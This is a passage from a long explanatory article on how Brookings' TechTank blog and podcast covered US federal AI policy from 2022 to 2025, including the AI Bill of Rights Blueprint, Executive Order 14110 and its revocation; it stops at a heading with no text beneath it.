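# Brookings TechTank on US federal AI policy: the executive actions and Congress, 2022 to 2026

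## TechTank and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

TechTank is the technology policy blog and biweekly podcast of the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington. Between 2022 and 2026, its writers and hosts followed the federal government's attempts to set rules for artificial intelligence, starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022.

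The Center dates from 2010, according to Brookings' *About the Center for Technology Innovation*. Its blog publishes short commentary on technology policy and its effects on fields such as health care and education. Podcast episodes are mostly interviews of 25 to 45 minutes. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center, co-hosts the podcast with Darrell West. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), she said she researches technology regulation and how AI and the digital divide affect vulnerable people. West, a political scientist who came from Brown University, was the Center's founding director, according to IndustryWeek's *Darrell M. West*.

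Brookings takes no institutional positions. Each publication carries a disclaimer that the views in it are solely those of its authors, and Turner Lee told Congress in 2025 that she was testifying in her individual capacity. The Brookings posts on the Blueprint mention "a diverse array of funders" without naming any, and they disclose no funding from technology companies.

### The Blueprint and its legal standing

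A White House policy paper such as the Blueprint is not legally binding. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and under certain circumstances it can have the same effect as a federal law, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*. But a later president can generally revoke it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Executive Orders*, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on powers Congress delegated. An act of Congress can bind companies as well as agencies, and a president cannot revoke it alone.

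The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022, after a year of public consultation. The blueprint covers any automated system that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services, whether or not the system is considered AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write it, told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that the scope doesn't depend on a definition of AI because what counted as AI in October might have changed by November.

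The five principles are:

1. Safe and effective systems. Developers should consult the communities a system will affect, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards, and they should be ready to withdraw it or never deploy it at all.
2. Algorithmic discrimination protections. Designers should check for unjustified differences in treatment or outcome by race, sex, age, disability and other legally protected traits, and should publish the results whenever possible.
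3. Data privacy. A system should collect only the data its context strictly requires, and people should have a say in what happens to data about them.
4. Notice and explanation. People should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly fix a problem.

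A technical companion takes up most of the Blueprint's 73 pages. For each principle, it gives examples of past harm, concrete expectations, and cases where a government or company already does something similar. Sorelle Friedler, then OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, called the expectations "a sort of checklist for action".

On the second page, OSTP stated that the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The principles also do not "prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency", and OSTP specifically named law enforcement, national security and intelligence. The statement about agency activity drew more criticism at Brookings than anything else in the document.

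### Agencies already at work

The Center held a panel on the Blueprint on 5 December 2022, and Brookings later published a blog post, *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*. Turner Lee probably wrote at least part of it, since she moderated the panel and the post repeats an argument about civil rights law that she made there. The post most likely appeared on TechTank, her Center's blog.

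TechTank reported that at least five federal agencies, including the Defense Department and the Agency for International Development, had adopted guidelines for their own use of automated systems. A few, including Energy, Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services, had set up offices to implement such guidelines. At least a dozen had issued "some sort of binding guidance" for the industries they oversee. But the two examples given, business guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Food and Drug Administration's principles for machine learning in medical devices, are closer to advice than to binding rules. The figures also combine work from before and after October 2022, so they measure agency activity but are weak evidence of the Blueprint's influence.

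Alex Engler, then a Brookings fellow who studied AI and government, had already made a more detailed inventory. His article, *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, ran in October in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, and Brookings reposted it on 21 November. He had little patience with the complaint that the principles were toothless, because OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth". Enforcement would come from the agencies, and he found six efforts worth highlighting:

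- The FTC had proposed rules on commercial surveillance and had ordered companies to delete algorithms built on illegally obtained data.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had issued technical guidance on hiring software and people with disabilities.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that they must explain a refusal of credit even when an AI system made the decision.
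- Health and Human Services was reviewing racial bias in health care algorithms.
- The Education Department had promised a first report on AI in teaching for early 2023.
- Housing and Urban Development was leading a multiagency plan on unfair property valuation, including errors by automated valuation models in mostly Black neighborhoods.

Engler called this "a really significant amount of progress" but listed gaps. Nobody had addressed the algorithms that set the price of college for many students. The Labor Department's only project on workplace surveillance concerned the monitoring of workers who were trying to unionize, and federal law enforcement had done almost nothing.

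The blind spots post attributed the uneven progress to staffing and to how far each agency had got with the AI guidance of the first Trump administration. Engler supplied evidence on the second point from agencies' responses to two direct instructions, which carried more authority than any white paper. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, required civilian agencies to list their unclassified uses of AI. The council in charge of the format asked for the department, system name and description, and almost every department supplied only those. A separate White House budget office directive of the same month asked agencies which of their legal powers might apply to AI. Health and Human Services cited 12 statutes. The Environmental Protection Agency replied in effect that it had no relevant authority, although it has regulated air quality models since 1978. Seven departments that Engler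 named, including Justice and Labor, did not answer at all.

Staffing was also thin. At the December panel, whose transcript Brookings published as *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Engler said only a handful of Education Department staff worked on these issues. Harlan Yu, the director of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, had read the racial equity plans that President Biden, on his first day in office, required of every agency, and found that only a few dealt with technology.

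Some agencies also lacked the power to demand data from companies. Engler told Hendrix that the FTC has this power but the EEOC does not, and that the EEOC can pursue an employer that uses discriminatory hiring software but not the vendor that sells it. He later proposed new agency powers to close such gaps. Venkatasubramanian suggested a partial workaround through a Labor Department office that can set hiring guidelines for any company with a federal contract.

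The TechTank post expressed even less trust in companies than in agencies. It called it "too ambitious" to expect self-regulation from firms that profit from the opacity of their systems, in a framework with no mandatory rules and no central body to enforce them. At the panel, Friedler answered that much of the Blueprint is already ordinary engineering. Software companies test their products and monitor them after release; OSTP wanted them to add tests for unequal effects on different groups and a way for people to get help when a system fails. She also said some firms had changed their practice after publishing their own AI principles. Her reply is fair where good practice is also profitable, but it does not address the post's central case, the company that makes money because customers cannot see what it infers about them.

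### The law enforcement exemption

The Brookings post described the "carving out of law enforcement" as perhaps "the greatest limitation" of the Blueprint. AI in policing, especially facial recognition, can lead to false arrests and harms people of color most. The Blueprint nonetheless exempted the agencies that use it, including the Capitol police, airport security and border officers. Engler had earlier called the nonbinding principles "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". He noted that nobody from law enforcement had spoken at the launch, and doubted that federal police would restrain their own use of facial recognition without orders from above.

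"Carving out" is a little too strong a description of how the Blueprint treated law enforcement. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) kept criminal justice on its list of sensitive domains that call for extra human review, and counted unlawful surveillance and excessive punishment among the harms in scope. OSTP also wrote that police agencies remain under existing oversight, and that the principle of notice might need adjusting to protect sources and methods. Because the Blueprint was not binding, it could not release anyone from a duty, so it is unclear what harm the disclaimer did.

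Jerome Greco, who supervised the digital forensics unit of the Legal Aid Society in New York, answered that at the panel. He conceded that police would probably have ignored the principles anyway, but said that exempting them in writing "emboldens them". In a criminal case, he explained, police run an image through facial recognition software, which returns a possible match. They put that person's photo in an array with others who look similar, and a witness picks the face that seems closest. Prosecutors then rely on the witness and never offer the software's output as evidence, so there is no hearing or cross-examination about it. Greco can challenge the photo array but not the original match. He said a statute could give him the right to challenge both.

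Greco had a related doubt about the fifth principle. A judge who overrides a risk score at sentencing takes the blame if the case ends badly, so following the score is safer. Having a human in the loop may change very little unless someone protects the people who override the machine.

Yu was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer, but thought that it was politically necessary and that the Blueprint was still a major step forward. Friedler did not address the objection, though nobody put it to her directly. After Greco's longest statement of it, Turner Lee said the subject needed its own panel and asked Friedler about data privacy instead. Among those who had worked on the Blueprint, Venkatasubramanian, who had left OSTP in August, came closest to replying. He told Hendrix that investigative tools escape scrutiny because police use them before a case reaches court, and called the governance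 of AI in law enforcement "still work in progress", a position close to Greco's.

### Three recommendations, and then a law

The Brookings post draws three recommendations from the panel. First, regulators should work sector by sector. Second, OSTP should extend its guidance to law enforcement, either through an addendum or by bringing in the relevant federal agencies, and officials should re-examine how police buy AI systems. Third, the White House should create a commission to find out whether civil rights laws written before the internet still work when software infers a person's race or sex from other data.

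The sectoral recommendation had the widest support in the room. The authors contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which they thought was struggling because it tried to cover everything in one law. Engler agreed that writing one set of rules for so many uses was "an incredibly hard, nearly unsolvable problem", but told the audience that the Act was practically certain to pass. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) describes the Act as recently passed.

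Yu supported the approach mainly because it brings more remedies into view, rather than for regulatory convenience. A tenant who missed rent in the pandemic and later paid may keep losing apartments because a data broker sells the old eviction filing to landlords. Seen as an AI problem, this calls for a better screening algorithm, but seen as a housing problem, it can also be addressed by having courts seal eviction records at filing so that brokers never get them.

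The weakness of a sectoral approach is that it depends on willing agencies. "If the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing," Engler said, giving law enforcement as his example. He wanted the White House to coordinate the agencies and press the reluctant ones. The post complained about the lack of a central governing body but did not explain how a more flexible, sector-by-sector system would make up for it. It turned to Congress, saying that "legislation might be the only way to make these rights stick". It called for new data privacy rules and clear requirements for auditing automated decisions in credit, housing, hiring, education and health care, but said that whether Congress would act "remains to be seen".

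The panel had been no more confident. When a Senate staffer asked about making the Blueprint enforceable, Engler said he "wouldn't bank on any of the current" AI bills and was hoping for a privacy law. An audience member offered a more hopeful precedent, a 1973 government report on computers and citizens' records that quickly led to the Privacy Act of 1974. The Blueprint led to no such law, and in September 2025 Turner Lee was still asking a House subcommittee for congressional action on data privacy and consumer protection.

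### What the departments did next

Yu had said that people would judge the Blueprint by the actions it led to, especially in federal agencies. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) made a first attempt to do so in *Who Followed the Blueprint*. Starting in October 2023, the three Virginia Commonwealth University researchers searched the public records of all 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint and for work after its release that matched any of its five principles.

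Only five departments (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) had mentioned the Blueprint by name in any public document. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but the researchers could not link that work to the Blueprint. Much of it continued earlier projects. Health and Human Services had issued a handbook on trustworthy AI in September 2021, and the Commerce Department's standards institute had begun work on its AI risk framework in July 2021. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, but under Executive Order 13960. Lage and colleagues concluded that executive orders, and public alarm after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, probably influenced the departments more than the Blueprint did.

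The study supports the blind spots post's main point, that a nonbinding paper would not do much alone, but it is weaker evidence than the headline numbers suggest. As the researchers acknowledge, a department that followed the Blueprint had no reason to cite it. Their count of twelve out of fifteen departments also leaves three exceptions, but they name only Interior and Transportation. They did not systematically examine independent agencies, which leaves out the FTC, the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, half of Engler's list and arguably the stronger half. Those three appear only once, as partners of the Justice Department in an April 2023 statement on enforcing existing law against biased automated systems. The study therefore tests the post's doubts about departments fairly well but barely addresses Engler's case for optimism. It does allow a check on one of his items,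 the Education Department's report, which came out in May 2023, a little later than promised.

Even policing policy changed somewhat. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security, which runs airport security and the border agencies that the post had singled out, issued a directive on face recognition. It allowed investigators to use the technology if they followed safeguards for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Lage and colleagues read this as a continuation of the department's earlier work, and none of their evidence connects it to the Blueprint.

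The Blueprint's clearest effect may have been indirect, so a search of departmental records would miss it. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* traces both Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, and the budget office's guidance to agencies back to the Blueprint. Some of its ideas thereby became presidential instructions, which agencies had to follow for as long as a president kept them in place.

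## Executive Order 14110 in force, October 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Unlike the Blueprint, it gave agencies tasks with deadlines and imposed one binding duty on private companies. TechTank's hosts, Darrell West and Nicol Turner Lee, commented on the order most fully outside TechTank. West did so in a Brookings roundtable, and Turner Lee did so in two roundtables, on another Brookings podcast, and before a House subcommittee. On TechTank, they discussed AI bias, safety and transparency in the episode *Tech Outlook for 2024*, which Lawfare carried.

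### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Most tasks had a named official and a deadline. The Commerce Department had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems, and the attorney general had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including bail, sentencing, and police surveillance. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions assigned to over 50 federal entities.

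Some of the tasks matched ideas from the Center's panel on the Blueprint. The Labor Department had to publish guidance on nondiscriminatory hiring for federal contractors, the route Venkatasubramanian had suggested. Housing and Urban Development had to address how landlords' screening systems use eviction records, which was Yu's example. But the order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulators such as the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Biden could only encourage them to consider using their powers.

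The order based companies' reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

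Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, meaning its learned parameters, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and any safety measures they had taken.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines stood in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, reaching the 10^26 threshold would take about eleven and a half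 days. Harris and Jaikaran noted that the threshold was above most models then in use, and cited an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just under it.

The section only required companies to report. It created no license and gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release. Until the government's testing guidelines were ready, companies had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run.

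### The October 2023 roundtable

In the week of the signing, 14 scholars contributed signed comments to Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* Most welcomed the order, but Mark MacCarthy and John Villasenor had opposite complaints about it.

MacCarthy approved of leaving AI to the specialized agencies, because AI's risks depend on how people use a model. But outside national security, he found "pretty slim pickings" among the new requirements for companies. Many agencies were to write voluntary standards, and even the standards for watermarking, which embeds a mark in AI output to show its origin, would bind only the government. He wanted legislation to strengthen the agencies.

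Villasenor thought the order already compelled too much. He argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to help produce goods for national security, and that Biden was using it to build a new regulatory regime for developers of large models. He also warned that if foreign adversaries obtained the reports on clusters and security measures, they would have a "target list."

MacCarthy and Villasenor largely agreed about what the order did, and both treated the Defense Production Act section as the part with legal force. MacCarthy wanted similar force elsewhere, while Villasenor objected to it even in that section. MacCarthy's remedy, a new statute, could also settle Villasenor's legal objection, since Congress would then have imposed the duty itself. Villasenor's security objection would remain, because any such scheme puts sensitive information in one government database. The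 location of a large data center is hard to hide, but a description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, took a view closer to MacCarthy's. He called the reporting duty the order's most consequential part, but said the president had little mandatory authority beyond it. He said anyone with a "beefy laptop" could still modify free open-source models, and the next president could overturn everything "with the stroke of a pen". In *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence*, an episode of Brookings' podcast The Current, Turner Lee also said that a new president would weaken the order unless Congress acted. The next president revoked it in January 2025.

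The economist Anton Korinek was glad that the administration took the safety risks of the most advanced AI models so seriously. He said he would "sleep a little better tonight", but he wanted more preparation for AI that might soon do virtually all white-collar work.

Two weeks later, Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023) were more critical of the safety provisions in a Brookings commentary, *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*. They argued that because the provisions rested on the Defense Production Act, the required testing covered only threats to national defense and critical infrastructure, and ignored many of the harms that worried the public. They also saw little justification for the size thresholds, and wrote that the definitions seemed to come straight from a policy document by OpenAI and others. That document was probably the "Frontier AI Regulation" paper,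 which Korinek had helped write. Their worry about thresholds is reasonable, since a fixed number of operations misses dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing. The order partly allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

In the Brookings roundtable, Turner Lee praised the White House for telling agencies to prevent discrimination in the AI they buy and use. But she asked how anyone could identify a civil rights violation inside an opaque system, who would decide whether it deserved punishment, and what recourse an injured person would have. The order addressed these questions only in part. For public benefits, it told the Health and Agriculture departments to address how people could appeal to a human reviewer. For hiring and housing, it mostly promised guidance. On The Current, she added that the order dealt chiefly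 with federal agencies, which were not her main worry.

### West's forecast for the 2024 election

West applauded the order but expected "a tsunami of disinformation in the 2024 elections" because generative AI had advanced, the race looked close, and domestic and foreign actors had strong reasons to interfere. He thought the order would do little to help, since watermarks could authenticate the government's own content but the order could not cover AI content from campaigns or from abroad. He wanted Congress to require campaigns to disclose AI-generated content in their communications.

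The order's timetable supports his doubts about its usefulness. Harris and Jaikaran's calendar lists a Commerce report on ways to label and detect AI content as due in June 2024, guidance on using those methods on 23 December, and instructions to agencies on labeling their own content in June 2025. Americans voted on 5 November 2024, so the practical steps would have come after the election even if agencies had met every deadline. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reports that by late October, Commerce had submitted its report and its standards institute, NIST, had launched a challenge to develop detection methods.

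The "tsunami" is harder to judge because West did not say what would count as one. His words would fit a large number of fakes that few voters saw, and might also fit a handful that changed many people's minds. He also did not clearly separate AI content from older kinds of deception. His evidence from the Israel-Hamas war included old videos presented as new and footage from other regions, neither of which requires generative AI.

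### Rules for the government's own AI

Two days after the signing, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published draft guidance on how agencies should use AI. Friedler and colleagues preferred the draft's treatment of generative AI to the order's because the draft required the same protections regardless of the technology. Friedler had a stake in that judgment, since the protections came partly from her own work on the Blueprint. OMB's director issued the final version on 28 March 2024, the order's 150-day deadline.

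The OMB guidance *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) first required agencies to check whether each AI use was "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting". A use qualified if the system's output was a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on people's safety or rights. Agencies had to presume that some uses were covered, including controlling robots in a workplace, screening job applicants, monitoring tenants in public housing and identifying criminal suspects.

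By 1 December 2024, agencies had to apply minimum practices to these uses or stop using the AI. They had to weigh benefits against risks in writing, test the system in realistic conditions, have it reviewed by someone not involved in its development, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting systems, they also had to look for unequal performance across demographic groups, consult affected communities, and notify people of adverse decisions. Where practicable, people could opt out of the AI or have a human reconsider a decision.

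Friedler and colleagues liked the list of presumed uses because it spared agencies from starting a risk assessment from scratch for every system. They also expected the rules to affect companies, since agencies had to apply them to AI they bought as well as AI they built.

The list also addressed part of the complaint about the Blueprint's treatment of police, because federal investigators who used facial recognition to identify suspects now had binding instructions. But they could delay notice during an active investigation, and they did not have to offer an opt-out. The guidance did not cover state and local police, so it did not help the defendants Greco represented in New York.

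Agencies could avoid the minimum practices in several ways. Each had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could decide after a documented risk assessment that a listed use did not actually affect rights or safety. The officer could also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report either decision to OMB within 30 days, and the agency generally had to publish a summary with its reasons. OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices, and the guidance did not cover AI in national security systems. Young also stated that the guidance created no rights for the public.

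All this depended on honest reporting by the agencies. Friedler gave a discouraging example in Brookings's first-anniversary roundtable (2024). The Justice Department's published list of AI uses for 2023, required by Executive Order 13960, had four entries. None was facial recognition, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found that the department used it extensively. Such an omission would matter more under the new guidance, because outsiders who could read a published waiver and dispute its reasons could not easily challenge a system they didn't know about.

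The four entries predate OMB's final guidance, so they are evidence of weak compliance only with the earlier order. Friedler presented them as a reason to watch the December deadline and asked whether agencies would report more fully by then.

### "White House Overreach on AI"

Turner Lee defended the order at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024 (Brookings dates her testimony to 20 March). She was the only witness the Democratic minority called. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the order (transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

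Chilson made the most detailed legal case. He said the Defense Production Act exists to protect the country's ability to supply its defense needs, and the United States already led the world in supplying AI. He argued that the reporting requirement would create sensitive documents without increasing production of anything else, and that the law did not let a president act before Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. Twenty state attorneys general had sent Commerce a similar objection the month before, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, later argued that the order stretched the law beyond its text and history.

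Critics also raised practical objections. Chilson thought companies might keep their models below the threshold or move abroad. Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's chairwoman, cited Villasenor's "target list", setting one Brookings scholar's argument against another's testimony. Some critics overstated what the order required. Mace complained that companies would have to share their secrets daily, but the order required reports on "an ongoing basis". Huddleston spoke of government-run red teaming, but companies were to report the results of their own tests.

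In her written testimony, *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance regime*, Turner Lee (2024) placed the order at the end of a long process that included the Blueprint, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and safety commitments from seven leading AI companies. She repeated the Blueprint post's figures on agency guidelines almost word for word. She took the companies' participation as a sign that government was not acting alone. Brookings disclosed that three of the seven, Google, Meta and Microsoft, gave it unrestricted donations, and said that donations had not influenced the findings.

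At the hearing, Turner Lee called the order "preparation" rather than overreach. She said Biden had used the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted, and that the act applied only to certain parts of the order. When Representative William Timmons asked whether executives could go to jail for failing to report, she agreed that enforcement needed clarification. When Mace asked whether Commerce could keep the companies' data out of foreign hands, given that someone had hacked the commerce secretary's email the year before, Turner Lee simply said yes.

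Her argument about Congress explains why Biden wanted to use an existing law, but not why this one gave him the power. The Federal Register text suggests a better defense by presenting the reports as a way to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. Having plenty of AI systems does little to help the military if it cannot trust them. That is a fair reply to Chilson's point that there was no shortage, though it still requires a broad reading of a law about production.

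The critics did not reject the whole order. Mace and Chilson saw value in the parts on the government's own use of AI. Thierer wanted policy to build on existing powers sector by sector, much as the Blueprint post had recommended.

### The first anniversary

On 30 October 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year on schedule. The attorney general had sent the president his report on AI in criminal justice, and the Labor Department had published its guidance for contractors, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024). The administration was assessing its own work, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), an outside assessment after 90 days, had also found swift progress. Many provisions only required officials to report, issue guidance or consider doing something,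 so completing them on time is weak evidence that AI systems became safer or fairer.

Contributors to the second Brookings roundtable, published shortly before the presidential election, also gave the agencies credit. Aaron Klein had complained in 2023 that the order largely ignored the Treasury and financial regulators, but he now called the Treasury's response "the gold standard". The order had required only a report on AI and cybersecurity from the Treasury, which also gathered financial regulators for a two-day symposium and asked the public about the uses and risks of AI in finance. This extra work reflects better on the Treasury than on the order. Klein was close to the work, since Brookings had co-hosted the symposium. He acknowledged that it was still unclear what regulators would do.

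Cameron Kerry considered the OMB guidance perhaps the most consequential result of the order. It would affect the wider market because agencies are large customers, and its risk categories resembled those in the European Union's AI Act. He also described a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, which began to fill the gap that OMB had left. An accompanying framework barred security agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people for exercising their rights, and gave the agencies 180 days to set up risk assessments.

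Courtney Radsch accepted that the agencies had done what the order required, but thought the order had done little about the power of a few technology companies. She believed that bringing their AI into government without new competition laws would entrench them further.

Turner Lee saw "essential progress" but asked, much as she had in 2023, how anyone would identify and remedy a civil rights violation in an opaque system. After a year of reports and guidance, she still found enforcement inadequate and wanted Congress to set clear rules on accountability.

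The roundtable's unsigned introduction was more generous. It praised the new US AI Safety Institute at NIST for its agreements with leading companies to test their models. It also counted NIST's risk management framework among the order's results, although NIST had published the framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order.

According to the introduction, the order's tenets "may outlive any possible repeal" because agencies were doing so much of the work themselves. This was plausible for the rules on government use, which Young had based partly on two acts of Congress, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. A new OMB director could rewrite the rules but could not repeal the acts, which would still require agencies to publish compliance plans and lists of their AI uses. The companies' reporting duty had a weaker legal basis, since the Defense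 Production Act did not itself require anyone to report on AI models. Turner Lee was more cautious in her own comment. Trump had already said he would revoke the order, and she thought it needed strong legislation to protect it from partisanship.

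## The revocation of the order and the Trump administration's replacement, 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. TechTank's hosts had told listeners to expect this, but TechTank appears not to have published a post or episode devoted to the revocation. This section therefore draws on forecasts that TechTank's contributors made in 2024, an April 2025 episode on AI inside government, and a Brookings roundtable that July.

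### What TechTank expected

Project 2025 was a 900-page plan for a conservative administration, led by the Heritage Foundation. Roxana Muenster, a Cornell doctoral student with a fellowship at the Center, reviewed its technology chapters in the TechTank blog post *Project 2025* (2024) and called its AI policy "neither clear nor comprehensive". The plan treated AI mainly as a contest with China and as a tool for tasks such as detecting Medicare abuse. It never mentioned OpenAI and paid little attention to privacy, copyright, lost jobs or deepfakes. Muenster attributed to Trump the promise to reverse Biden's order, which he considered government overreach. She and West discussed her findings on 5 August in the episode *What Project 2025 says about AI, antitrust, and public radio* (2024).

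In its summary of the 16 September episode *What do Vance and Walz have to say about tech policy?* (2024), Brookings described JD Vance, then a vice-presidential candidate, as a "staunch advocate" of antitrust reform, broadband access and AI regulation. Five months later, as vice president, Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In hindsight, the description fit his criticism of large technology platforms much better than his views on AI.

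The hosts' predictions were more accurate in Brookings' *What a Trump presidency means for tech* (2024), a TechTank episode from the week after the election. West predicted that Trump would reverse Biden's order "if not on day one shortly thereafter". He expected federal agencies to use much more AI, with fewer safeguards, and the White House to prefer voluntary compliance by companies over mandates. He also thought regulation would move to the states. Trump tried to restrain the states with another order in December 2025.

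Turner Lee also expected repeal but doubted that it would undo everything. Agencies had appointed chief AI officers and written guidance to suit their own legal powers, and career staff were carrying out the work. She compared repeal to removing a book's cover but leaving its chapters. But she wondered whether the work would survive an administration that thought federal workers were "easy to get rid of".

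West repeated his forecast the week before the inauguration. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk* raised the possibility that Elon Musk, who had called for a pause in advanced AI research in 2023, might protect some of Biden's policies. West was not confident that Trump would keep Biden's "AI executive action", because Trump "leans towards a lighter touch on regulation". The article was mostly about an order on data centers Biden had signed that week, so it is unclear which order West meant. He was right either way, since Trump revoked EO 14110 within a week and the data center order in July. The forecast was not difficult, because Trump had promised to repeal EO 14110 and the Republican platform had condemned Biden's approach.

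### The orders of 20 and 23 January

In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. EO 14110 was fifty-ninth on the list, which also included Biden's first-day order on racial equity. That order had led to the agency plans that Yu read before the Center's 2022 panel. Trump accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" but gave no reason specific to AI.

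The revocation ended the president's instructions to agencies and removed the basis for the companies' reporting duty, but it did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done. Trump told his domestic and economic policy advisers to review all actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. His national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

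Three days later, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt only with AI. According to the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), this order revoked Biden's. In fact its text refers to EO 14110 as already revoked. It did three other things:

- It told White House officials to look immediately for actions under EO 14110 that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime.
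- It gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's two sets of guidance, on how agencies use AI and how they buy it.
- It gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed their tasks. That is true of the reports and guidelines, but the companies' duty to report was ongoing, so ending it was a real change. A few tasks due in 2025 also lapsed, including instructions to agencies on labeling their own AI content.

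Some of Biden's other AI policies survived for a while. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that Trump had left in place two January 2025 orders, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump might have kept the data center order because he wanted the AI industry to grow. But Trump revoked that order on 23 July, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI also outlasted Trump's first week in office, but a later Trump directive rescinded it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

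### The case for repeal

The administration argued that Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", which would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. The White House fact sheet named no company that had delayed a model or left the country because of the order. It also referred to burdens on companies "developing and deploying AI", although the order itself burdened companies only with the reporting duty.

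Outside supporters of repeal worried more about where the order might lead. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, argued that a "top-down, one-size-fits-all" order threatened innovation and invited regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. The R Street Institute's *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess* said the administration had "rightly hit the reset button". Shane Tews, also of AEI, told the Washington Examiner that innovation "needs some room to breathe". She agreed that several people should approve a risky step before a company takes it, but did not think the government had to be one of them.

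The complaint about capture has some support from a critic on the other side, since Friedler noticed in 2023 that the order's definitions resembled a policy paper by OpenAI and others. The "one-size-fits-all" complaint is less fair because Biden had given most of the work to specialized agencies, which MacCarthy liked about the order.

### Did the agencies' work outlive the order?

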